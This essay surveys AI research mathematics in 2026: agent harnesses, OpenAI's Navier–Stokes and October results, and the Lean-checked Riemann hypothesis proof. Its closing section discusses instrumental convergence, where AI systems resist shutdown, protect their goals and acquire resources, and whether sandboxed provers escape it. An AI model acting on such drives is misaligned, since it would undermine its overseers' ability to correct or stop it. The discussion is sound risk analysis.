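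The choice of problems also favored the agents. Liu's team tried the second matroid problem after a colleague, Ronnie Cheng, mentioned that he had solved it and that GPT-5.5 Pro could not. On a problem chosen because the model failed, the agent can only match the model or do better. Liu acknowledges that his examples are selected and that he is biased. He gives no failure rate for his agents that could be compared with Aletheia's results on 700 problems.

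These examples show that orchestration can produce proofs that the ordinary product didn't. The Hartshorne case is the most convincing, because GPT-6 Astra was among the strongest models available and experts had failed with it despite repeated attempts. But this case doesn't show whether seven workers without code or search could have found the same proof.

Human suggestions could matter as much as the harness. Two mathematicians used Pharos on a problem about networks of shortest paths, and at first it didn't improve their result. After they gave it a relevant paper and a new bound, it made a large improvement within about an hour. One of them then suggested that this problem and another might fit a common framework, and Pharos worked out a definition that covered both.

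### A comparison with equal computation

The best-controlled comparison in Liu's notes concerns OSVerify, a proof-checking agent he also helped to build. One agent divides a proof into pieces and proposes errors, and another judges whether each is real. Liu doesn't mention search or code in his description of this process.

The developers tested how many wrong proofs each method could reject while rejecting no more than 5% of correct ones. They used the public model gpt-oss-120b on 94 answers to First Proof problems. Under that limit, a single reading wasn't useful, a vote among 16 readings caught 36% of the wrong proofs, and OSVerify caught 58%. OSVerify also beat voting whenever the two methods used the same number of tokens.

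The way a harness divides up the work can improve a model's results without more computation and apparently without outside information. A model that misses an error in a whole proof may recognise it when asked about the step that contains it.

A weaker model in a good harness can find errors that stronger models miss. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra checked an early proof of the Manin constant conjecture in number theory in 12 rounds and found nothing wrong. OSVerify, running the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found an error. This is a single example that the developers chose.

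### Which parts of a harness stronger models absorb

A harness can become outdated when the model inside it improves. Danus gave its workers small steps of about ten minutes and consulted GPT-5.5 Pro every hour or two. Pharos dropped these consultations and gave each worker problems that take one to two hours. Liu now advises against using Danus with the strongest models, because it has held them back.

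He expects parts that make up for a model's weaknesses to disappear, such as detailed step-by-step instructions and tricks for retrieving information. He thinks parts that organise the work are more likely to last. These include limiting how much text each agent has to read and keeping the agent that writes a proof separate from the one that checks it.

None of these lasting parts is in itself an agentic affordance. Without code or web access, a developer could still split a long proof among several copies of a model, store their verified lemmas and give each copy only the lemmas it needs. Such a system would be more autonomous than a model that answers once, because it could set its own intermediate goals and pursue them for days.

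A stronger model may have learned more theorems and need fewer searches, as ByteDance's later prover did, but it still needs search to find papers published after its training ended. These agents also still use code. Danus ruled out large numerical computations, but Pharos, which replaced it and uses a stronger model, allows them within a budget, so in this case the stronger model has more tools.

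## OpenAI's open-problem results of 2026: one agent or ten thousand

Danus solved its matroid problem with seven workers. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026. A month later it published hundreds of other results and credited nearly all of them to single agents, each answering one prompt. Press reports attribute both efforts to the same unreleased model. But OpenAI didn't set them up as a comparison, and they differ in much more than the number of agents, so comparing them may not show whether research mathematics needs large groups of agents.

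### The results of May and August

OpenAI's first widely noticed result of the year came in May, on Erdős's question of how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 points with unit spacing has 180 such pairs, a little under two per point. Erdős showed that a carefully chosen grid spacing does slightly better, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. He proposed an upper bound of *n*^(1+o(1)) pairs, which means that for any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the count stays below *n* to that power once *n* is large enough.

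Liu writes that an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's claim with a construction from algebraic number theory, and that nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the team simply asked a language model trained for general reasoning whether Erdős was right, and the model produced hundreds of pages of logic and calculation.

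A program like AlphaEvolve's can count the unit distances in any one set of points. But the conjecture is about how fast the count grows, so no single set can refute it. Refuting it requires a proof about an infinite family of sets, which suits a model that writes arguments. Describing the model as a general reasoner doesn't settle whether it could also run code.

On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten more results, from an early version of Astra, and published Lean proofs of all ten. One result is that non-sofic groups exist. A group is an algebraic structure that describes symmetry, and it is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can imitate it as closely as one likes. Mathematicians had not known whether every group was sofic.

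Commentators disagree about how much these results cost. Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each, at the token prices of its GPT-5.6 Sol model. However, the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as putting the "total number of tokens" for "these problems" at roughly $2,000. That reads most naturally as the cost of all ten, or about $200 each. The figure probably leaves out failed attempts, and Willison noted that OpenAI didn't report how many there were. If nine in ten attempts had failed and every attempt had cost $200, each success would have cost $2,000.

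Little is known about which tools the model used. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that the metadata for the Lean proofs lists Codex and a running time of one week. Codex runs code, so the model almost certainly had a computer and Lean while it formalised the proofs. It is unclear whether it also had them while it looked for the original arguments.

Other models soon repeated some of this work with less support. Thezvi also quotes a claim that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable both proved the existence of non-sofic groups in their ordinary chat interfaces. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* describes a stricter test. Anthropic's Levent Alpöge said that the public version of Claude Fable had reproduced about half of the ten results within 24 hours, from a generic prompt and without the internet.

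If Alpöge is right, a model can reach about five of these results without open-world access, though his claim doesn't rule out the use of code. Fable also had an advantage that Astra lacked, because someone chose its problems knowing that a model had just solved them. Alpöge works for OpenAI's main rival, and eWeek called for a public like-for-like comparison.

The ten results also started an argument about credit. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claimed that there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. The mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that two recent papers showed work on soficity had not stalled. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to credit the ideas in those papers properly, and he blamed the company's publicity for the exaggeration. OpenAI replied that it would make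 small updates to its paper.

### How OpenAI organised the Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI began training the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof on 28 August and launched the run on 1 September, while training continued. The agents tried several easier problems and every open Millennium Prize problem, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. They worked in groups of various sizes and could use code and the cached copy of the internet. OpenAI monitored and isolated them.

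The official Navier–Stokes problem offers four statements to prove. Under statements A and B, a smooth flow always stays smooth, and under statements C and D, some flow breaks down. OpenAI gave A and B to some groups and C and D to others so that it would not have to guess the answer.

The most useful lead came from one of the easier problems, which concerned the Euler equations. These describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion. Nearly 100 agents worked on the problem for about 50 hours and found that such a fluid can break down even if no outside force acts on it. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution in their prompts. It switched the agents to a further trained version of the model when one became available.

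Agents shared ideas within their group by sending each other messages. To spread ideas between groups, OpenAI's researchers used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group, then wrote follow-up prompts based on them. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. Since people made the main strategic decisions, the run is poor evidence that thousands of agents can manage a research programme by themselves.

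### Thirteen million tokens per agent

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes, and the winning group had about 10,000 members, so the average load was

130,000,000,000 / 10,000 = 13,000,000 tokens

or roughly a hundred novels' worth of text per agent. If the total includes other groups that worked on the same problem, the true figure for the winning group is lower.

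The agents also sent 2.7 million messages, about 270 each. That is one message for every 48,000 tokens, so nearly all of their output was their own work rather than messages to each other.

Ten thousand agents running for all 88 hours would add up to 880,000 hours, or about a century. The real total was probably smaller, because OpenAI moved many of the agents to Navier–Stokes only after the Euler result.

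Willison estimated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all its problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million, or about $650 per agent. The $6.5 million agrees with the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI's executives mentioned to reporters, and is more than 3,000 times the reported token bill for all ten August results combined.

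None of these figures shows that the agents needed to cooperate. Suppose that one agent working alone had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the proof. A single attempt would almost certainly fail, but 10,000 separate attempts would produce at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

without a single message. OpenAI would only have needed a way to recognise the correct proof. On this assumption the group is just a large amount of test-time compute. Messages and shared insights could have raised the odds a great deal, especially if different agents solved different parts of the proof. But OpenAI didn't report a run in which the agents worked separately, nor one in which they had no code or no literature.

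### Whether the result solves the Millennium problem

OpenAI proved statements C and D, which allow an outside force to act on the fluid. Whether this counts as solving the problem depends on how much that force matters. If the fluid has density 1, the equations say that

*f* = ∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* + ∇*p* − *ν*∇²*u*

where *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* the pressure, *ν* the viscosity and *f* the force. A solver who may choose *f* can start with a flow that breaks down and use the equation to calculate the force that would produce it. For most such flows the force itself becomes infinite, which the problem forbids. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches as it speeds up. The terms on the right become enormous but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

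The official wording allows this, so a correct proof answers the question as the Clay Institute posed it. Without a force, *f* is zero everywhere and the solver cannot adjust it. Liu points out that OpenAI's result does not address this unforced problem, and it leaves statements A and B undecided. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, posted a proof of breakdown without a force, written with heavy use of AI. Liu notes that when he wrote, nobody had independently checked the proof and the pair had not released its numerical part. Their argument relies on that computation, whereas OpenAI describes its own proof as analytical, although code may have helped its agents find their vortex.

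### The dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge

OpenAI started its run after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It later traced the rumour to Buckmaster and Alpöge. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* explains that the pair had in fact solved the forced version of the Euler problem, a stepping stone to Navier–Stokes.

Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had found out about their progress and adopted their method. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this. He said the company's model had solved the Euler problem in a totally different way, although its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's.

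OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that it accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It also offered to show them all of its prompts.

The similarity of method doesn't prove copying. Two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had spent the previous few years working out a possible approach, according to Scientific American, and both teams could have built on it. OpenAI's agents may have read about it in their cached copy of the internet.

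Even on OpenAI's account, the agents had some outside help that an agent working alone from a problem statement would not have had. The rumour was a hint that at least one very hard problem was now within reach of AI, and because of it OpenAI spent millions of dollars on finding out.

### Hundreds of results from single prompts

The October release contained 722 manuscripts, which OpenAI sorted into 372 families. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says that a family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model produced most of the results by following one fixed procedure, which used, on average, as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most powerful subscription product.

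OpenAI said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*), but nobody outside the company had verified this. The prompt, quoted in part in *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), included an instruction to resolve the problem even if it was "open". That instruction may matter, since a model that recognises a famous unsolved problem might otherwise give up or summarise what is known.

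The most celebrated claim concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with how prime numbers are distributed. The function takes complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the function is never zero at a number whose real part is above 1/2. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a region that keeps narrowing as the imaginary part grows. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI's manuscript excludes them from a strip of constant width, covering every real part above 7/8.

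However, Free Press Journal lists this result among the exceptions to the fixed procedure, along with a proof of the Hodge conjecture for a special class of geometric objects. Both results are closely related to Millennium problems. OpenAI may have used more computation, agents or human guidance for them, so they aren't evidence of what one agent can achieve from one prompt.

Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives a success rate of about 9%, compared with 0.6% for Aletheia's new solutions to Erdős problems. The two lists of problems differed, and a family may answer more than one question, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how much better the newer model was. OpenAI also published only the results it considered significant. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that the company released no data on the problems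 the model failed to solve.

The three-hour average seems to cover only the successes. If the failures took just as long, the whole effort used about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for each family. That is still far less than the Navier–Stokes run, though the units don't match exactly, because ChatGPT Pro may run several copies of a model at once.

Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results* (2026) quotes Scientific American's comment that a single agent would be "a striking difference" from the group of agents used on Navier–Stokes. It would be, but the problems also differed, and the model may have too. Hindustan Times and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) both link the October results to the Navier–Stokes model, while thezvi says only that it was "presumably" the same one. OpenAI was still training that model in September, so the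 October results may come from a stronger version.

OpenAI hasn't reported a fair comparison, which would give Navier–Stokes to a single agent or give 10,000 agents some of the problems that the single agent couldn't solve. Its results could mean that one agent is enough for many open problems and that the hardest need much more computation. But a single agent could also have solved Navier–Stokes given enough attempts.

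### Whether the single agent had tools

If the October agent worked only in text, the release would be by far the strongest evidence that AI can do research mathematics without agentic tools. If it had the same tools as the Navier–Stokes agents, the release shows only that one agent is often enough, without thousands of others.

Dent, Free Press Journal and Hindustan Times describe the prompt, the computation or the number of problems, but not whether the agent could run code, search the literature or query Lean. The Lean proofs in the release don't show whether the agent had these tools either, since OpenAI could have added the proofs after the model had finished, as it did for Navier–Stokes.

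The agent probably had at least some tools. The Navier–Stokes agents had code and cached web pages a month earlier, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to remove them. This is a guess, and people use the word "agent" too loosely for it to add much support.

Full transcripts would settle the matter, but OpenAI published abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten families. International Business Times, citing Scientific American, reports that the company did not publish its prompts, apart presumably from lines like the one thezvi quotes. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an independent advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to disclose details such as the model, prompts and computation. A list of tools would be just as useful as a transcript and much easier to provide.

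| Result | Agents | Code | Literature | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances (May) | One model | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Ten results (August) | Not stated | For formalising; otherwise not stated | Not stated | Proofs of all ten |
| Unforced Euler (September) | Nearly 100 | Yes | Cached internet | Not stated |
| Navier–Stokes (September) | About 10,000 | Yes | Cached internet | Afterwards, with GPT-6 Astra |
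| Most October results | One each | Not stated | Not stated | Proofs of some; use while solving not stated |

### How many manuscripts are correct

Hindustan Times counted 127 solved problems with Lean proofs, or 34% of 372. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results, and Liu writes that about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release. These figures may not conflict, because manuscripts, families and problems are different units and OpenAI said it would keep adding Lean proofs.

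On 7 October, the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof. Thezvi notes that none of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI revised another fourteen manuscripts to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs.

Seventeen corrections among 722 manuscripts is about 2%, but the true error rate could be much higher. Many of the papers run to more than 100 pages, and nobody could have read them all in a day. Liu reports that OSVerify found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had overlooked in each of 11 OpenAI manuscripts. He doesn't describe the 11 as a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate the error rate for the collection. But the mistakes suggest that, even at this level, a model's approval of its own proof is weak evidence that the proof is correct.

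Some papers are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. The colleague thought the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. It could be a long time before anyone confirms a correct proof in such a paper.

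Even if only the 127 solutions with Lean proofs are correct, and assuming their formal statements are right, the model solved about 3% of the problems it tried, including many that specialists had failed to solve for years. Doubts about the unverified manuscripts therefore bear more on how many problems it solved than on whether it can do research mathematics.

Mathematicians also object to the companies' use of open problems as benchmarks. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned in an open letter that this practice could close off lines of research without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 other mathematicians signed the letter. OpenAI says it consulted the advisory group on how to release the October results and will pay for conferences to help people understand them. The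 group has not endorsed the findings.

### Epoch AI's Erdős test

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* complains that AI companies have produced the most impressive results but disclosed little about how. Its alternative is a test with fixed problems, a fixed budget and public code.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes how Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose 68 of the 652 problems then open in the online database of Erdős's questions. He looked for interesting and difficult problems, which should exclude many of the obscure questions that Aletheia had answered. To solve a problem, a system must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. Epoch AI (2026) gives each model one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

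GPT-6 Astra, one of five systems in the first evaluation, solved two problems (3%). At Willison's price of $50 per million output tokens, $300 buys at most six million tokens, less than half of what the average Navier–Stokes agent wrote. A model might also find a proof in ordinary language but exhaust the budget while formalising it. The score therefore shows what Astra can do on one modest budget, and is consistent with the results of OpenAI's larger efforts.

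By late October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, so many problems on the list were solvable that autumn. Epoch counts every solution, whether or not AI was involved. All 17 solutions appeared after June 2026, the latest published knowledge cutoff of any model Epoch had tested, so those models are unlikely to have learned any of the solutions in training.

Epoch links to transcripts of a model's reasoning and the code it ran, so readers can see whether a computation led to the proof. The test doesn't include a run without tools. To add one, Epoch would have to accept proofs in ordinary language and find experts to grade them, or have the model write its Lean proof without seeing any error messages.

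## The Riemann hypothesis proof and the role of machine checking

Epoch AI's Erdős test accepts only proofs in Lean, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous mathematical result of 2026, was also written in Lean. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had announced the Jacobian counterexample, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November. He posted about 17 million lines of code and a four-page note on his website, but no paper. Specialists confirmed the proof the next day, before anyone fully understood it.

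The Riemann zeta function is zero at every negative even number. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. This matters because the zeros control how far the primes can deviate from their expected distribution. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) gives the example of the first trillion whole numbers, where a standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes and is wrong by only 38,262. If the hypothesis is true, this error can never grow much faster than the square root of the number counted up to, which for a trillion is a million.

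Alpöge's proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function but describe narrower groups of primes, such as those ending in 7.

### Direction, technical steps and formalisation

Nearly everything known about how Alpöge and Claude found the proof comes from Alpöge's note. Hindustan Times reports that he started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove an analogous result in an easier setting than the whole numbers. The method counts points by building a polynomial that is zero at each of them, with every zero repeated many times. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, counting repeats, so if the degree is 1,000 and each zero repeats 10 times, there can be at most 100 points. Stepanov used derivatives to produce the repeats, but whole numbers have no derivative that would do this.

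The new proof replaces the derivatives with a long chain of theta lifts, transformations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Claude suggested a chain of length √*X*, where *X* is the size of the sum over primes that the proof has to bound. If *X* is a trillion, the chain has about a million lifts.

Hindustan Times credits Alpöge with the idea of the chain and Claude with its length, but Freedom Bunker credits Claude with the whole step. Alpöge may not be able to settle the disagreement. He wrote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them, which he took from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

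The work took about six weeks. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) dates its start to 6 October, the breakthrough to 15 November and the generalised hypothesis to the following day. Alpöge wrote that he and Claude had also formalised the argument, but the published accounts don't give dates for the formalisation.

An earlier project suggests that the formalisation began well before 16 November. A team of Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had proved in the 1990s. Anthropic reports that the agents wrote about 13 million lines of Lean from 7 to 17 August. At that rate, the 17.4 million lines for the Riemann hypothesis would have taken about 13 days, but Alpöge released them four days after the last date in his timeline. Unless Claude worked much faster in November, it was probably writing Lean while the search was still going on.

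Alpöge couldn't vouch for all of Claude's steps, yet on the night of 15 November he was confident enough to ask Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about announcing the result. His confidence may have come from Lean, although it could also have come from repeated checks by Claude in ordinary language.

### Tools and agents

Claude did not work autonomously, since Alpöge steered the research. It had Lean for the formalisation, but it is unknown whether it could run other code or search the literature. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the model only as an internal version of Claude. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Alpöge has not revealed his prompts or how much computation he used, and that Anthropic declined to comment. The number of agents has not been made public either.

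The best available evidence about tools comes from an earlier result on the same function. In August, Claude raised the share of the zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) is a transcript of one agent that contributed. Another copy of Claude gave the agent an idea, and it worked for three and a half hours, making 53 tool calls, none of them to the network. It found that the idea didn't work, then used the same mathematical object in a different way to reach a partial result.

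So in August, Claude was using tools and seeing the results while it looked for a proof, at least in this part of the work. Anthropic is unlikely to have taken those tools away for a harder problem two months later. But the transcript leaves out the model's reasoning, so it is hard to judge how much the tools helped even in August.

### How specialists checked the proof in a day

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 files without an error, a process in which Lean's kernel checks each file. TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* reports that dozens of people independently built the library and obtained the same proof file.

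This established that the code was a valid proof of some statement. To confirm that the statement was the Riemann hypothesis, specialists compared the code's final theorem with the version in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Loeffler and Stoll had described the project that produced the Mathlib version twenty months earlier, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have worded it to make the proof easier. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that two independent tools matched five main theorems, including those about Dirichlet L-functions, to their intended statements.

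An author could also cheat by adding an assumption. Lean lets users declare any statement an axiom, so someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. Sutherland found only the three that are standard in Lean mathematics, one of which lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection.

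The kernel might have a bug. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that people have written versions of it in several programming languages, because the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. One independent checker, nanoda, accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, in just over three. A third, lean4lean, reached its limit on computing steps in five files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

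Lean files can also contain programs that run during compilation. A malicious one might interfere with the check, so the specialists exported the finished proof as plain data and ran the checkers on that. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

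On 21 November, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which support Lean and Mathlib, announced "full confidence" in the proof. They certified the statement and the proof of the classical hypothesis. Some extra checks were still running the next day, including a second pass by Lean's official kernel over the whole export.

A rival proof shows how unusual this speed was, because it was much shorter but far slower to check. At almost the same time, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford professor, posted a proof of the generalised hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher who had worked on it for twelve years without AI. GeekWeek's *Wielkie odkrycie matematyczne z udziałem AI. Kto zgarnie milion dolarów?* (2026) gives its length as 940 pages. Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann* notes that it had no Lean version,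 so it was too early to know whether it was correct.

### The Clay Institute's position

The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided by early December whether Alpöge could receive its million-dollar prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era". The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes him as saying that conversations were continuing.

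The existing rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. No journal had published a full account by December 2026, so under these rules the institute couldn't consider an award before December 2028.

In his first statement, Bridson called the announcement historic but predicted a long and difficult path to "real understanding". Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press that a proof that passes the computer's check will very probably satisfy him, but that he still has to work to understand it.

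### From 17 million lines to 76,000

News reports repeated Alpöge's remark that the proof would fill more than 250,000 pages in ordinary language. On 23 November he apologised and said it had been a joke, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He also acknowledged that the code contained a lot of unnecessary material.

Two days later, Luke Sernau and other Anthropic staff published two shorter versions, one easier to read and the other as compact as possible. The last column below is for a reader who spends one minute per line, eight hours a day, 250 days a year.

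| Version | Lines of Lean | Files | Time to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.4 million | 175,187 | About 145 years |
| Readable | About 300,000 | 801 | 2.5 years |
| Compact | About 76,000 | 792 | About 8 months |

No one could have verified the original by reading it. A small team could plausibly read the compact version, though ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that no mathematician had yet read it all when it came out. The need for a machine check therefore depended partly on how Claude first wrote the proof, and may weaken as people simplify the argument. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write an explanation in ordinary language. It had reached 265 pages by 22 November, with several steps still missing.

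Lean also helped shorten the proof. Volunteers had tried to delete code that the final theorem didn't use, but this could remove only about 8%, and their trimmed version never compiled. Sernau's team had Claude expand the definitions into one long argument, simplify it across file boundaries and divide it up again. Some parts needed new arguments. At every stage, Lean could check whether the revised proof still worked. In a text-only proof, each round of cuts could have introduced an error that nobody noticed.

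This kind of revision may not need many agents. ITHome quotes an outside developer who said he had rewritten about 70% of the proof in 35,000 lines with a single GPT-6.2 Sol agent on a $100 ChatGPT plan. He was working from a proof he knew to be correct, and he hadn't finished.

### Could a text-only model have handed over its proof?

A developer could have a model without tools write a proof in ordinary language and a separate system formalise it. People already work this way. In 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check one of his proofs because nobody else knew the field well enough, and Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* reports that they confirmed it after half a year. AI has made this step much faster, as the ten-day formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests.

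Anthropic also separated producing the argument from formalising it for its August result on the zeta function. Claude (2026) credits the argument to the model and notes that staff member Eric Easley organised the Lean version. Liu describes another case from August, in which Claude wrote a 108-page manuscript under Alpöge's direction on whether the six-dimensional sphere can have a complex structure, meaning consistent coordinates made of complex numbers. Someone else then formalised the proof. Both cases show that a readable text can come before the formal proof, but not that a model without tools could have found the argument.

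The length of the Riemann code is not a strong objection to this approach. ITHome reports that the final argument needs only 6.6% of the original code. The rest builds the mathematics the argument relies on, much of which was missing from Mathlib. A text-only model could cite an established theorem in one sentence and leave the formalising system to prove it. The citation might be wrong, however, as Aletheia's sometimes were.

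The main loss would be feedback during the search. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 lemmas, and the model gets each one right 99% of the time. If Lean checks each lemma at once, the model can redo the wrong ones, and the whole proof takes about 1,010 attempts. If nothing is checked until the end, the chance that all 1,000 are right is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000. This exaggerates the cost, because the model could catch some mistakes by rereading its work, and a good formalising system can repair small gaps. The expensive mistakes are false lemmas that can't be repaired. A model that proved one in the first week of a six-week search could spend the other five building on it.

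Feedback also matters to the person directing the work. Alpöge could pursue an argument in a field he hadn't mastered, perhaps because Lean confirmed the steps he couldn't judge. With a text-only model, he would have had to rely on Claude's assessment of its own proof, find specialists to read each part, or wait for the formalisation.

A developer could reduce these losses by formalising each part of the proof as soon as the text model finished it. But if the developer gave Lean's errors back to the model, it would again be using verifier feedback, only more slowly. To keep the model tool-free, the developer would have to leave Lean's errors out of each new attempt.

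## Risk from a sandboxed prover and from an agent with open access

A developer who hides Lean's errors from a model to keep it tool-free gives up useful feedback and should expect some safety in return. How much depends on why tools would make an AI system dangerous. The best-known argument concerns instrumental convergence, the tendency for the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, to be useful for very different goals.

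### Why different goals lead to the same steps

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm, keep their goals from changing and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will*. Some intermediate goals make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent can do little for its goal after someone switches it off, so nearly any goal about the future gives it a reason to prevent shutdown, even if it doesn't value its own survival. It also has a reason to resist changes to its goals, because a later version with different goals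 would stop working towards the present ones.

An AI system isn't safe just because its goal is mathematical. In one of Bostrom's examples, a superintelligent system whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would, in many situations, have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and to remove potential threats, including people. Even a small goal might not be safe. Bostrom also imagines an agent that has to make 32 paperclips and, after making them, keeps using more resources to verify that it has. A system whose goal was to be certain of a theorem could keep rechecking its proof in the same way.

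The argument does require the system to have goals about outcomes and to choose its actions for their expected effects. The system also needs a model of the world broad enough to include things like computers, money and the people who might switch it off, and it must be able to affect them.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) calls the ability to make and carry out plans in this way "agentic planning", and calls a sufficiently broad model of the world "strategic awareness". It counts AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an agentic planner. But AlphaGo has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the Go board and so can't predict what would happen if someone unplugged it.

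The paper doesn't require an agent to have any particular means of acting, so a system that can only answer questions may count as one. A system without tools could therefore still have a motive to seek power.

### The case that a closed prover is different

AlphaProof seems to fall outside the argument for the same reason as AlphaGo. It searches only over statements that remain to be proved, its actions are Lean tactics, and its reward depends on whether the checker accepts the proof. More computing power would help it prove hard theorems, but no tactic can obtain it, and text that isn't valid Lean only produces an error. Because no sequence of legal moves leads to more machines or more influence, training never rewards acquiring them.

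A prover of this kind also has little reason to avoid shutdown. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) describes a formal prover, separate from DeepSeekMath-V2, whose training gave each proof a reward of 1 if the checker accepted it and 0 otherwise. Nothing that happened after the verdict could change the reward. The training therefore gave the model no obvious reason to acquire longer-term goals, though this doesn't prove that it has none.

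A weak form of convergence can still appear inside a closed environment. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The reward depended only on who saw whom, but the players learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. The hiders locked up a ramp they had no direct use for, because the seekers could have used it to get over their defences.

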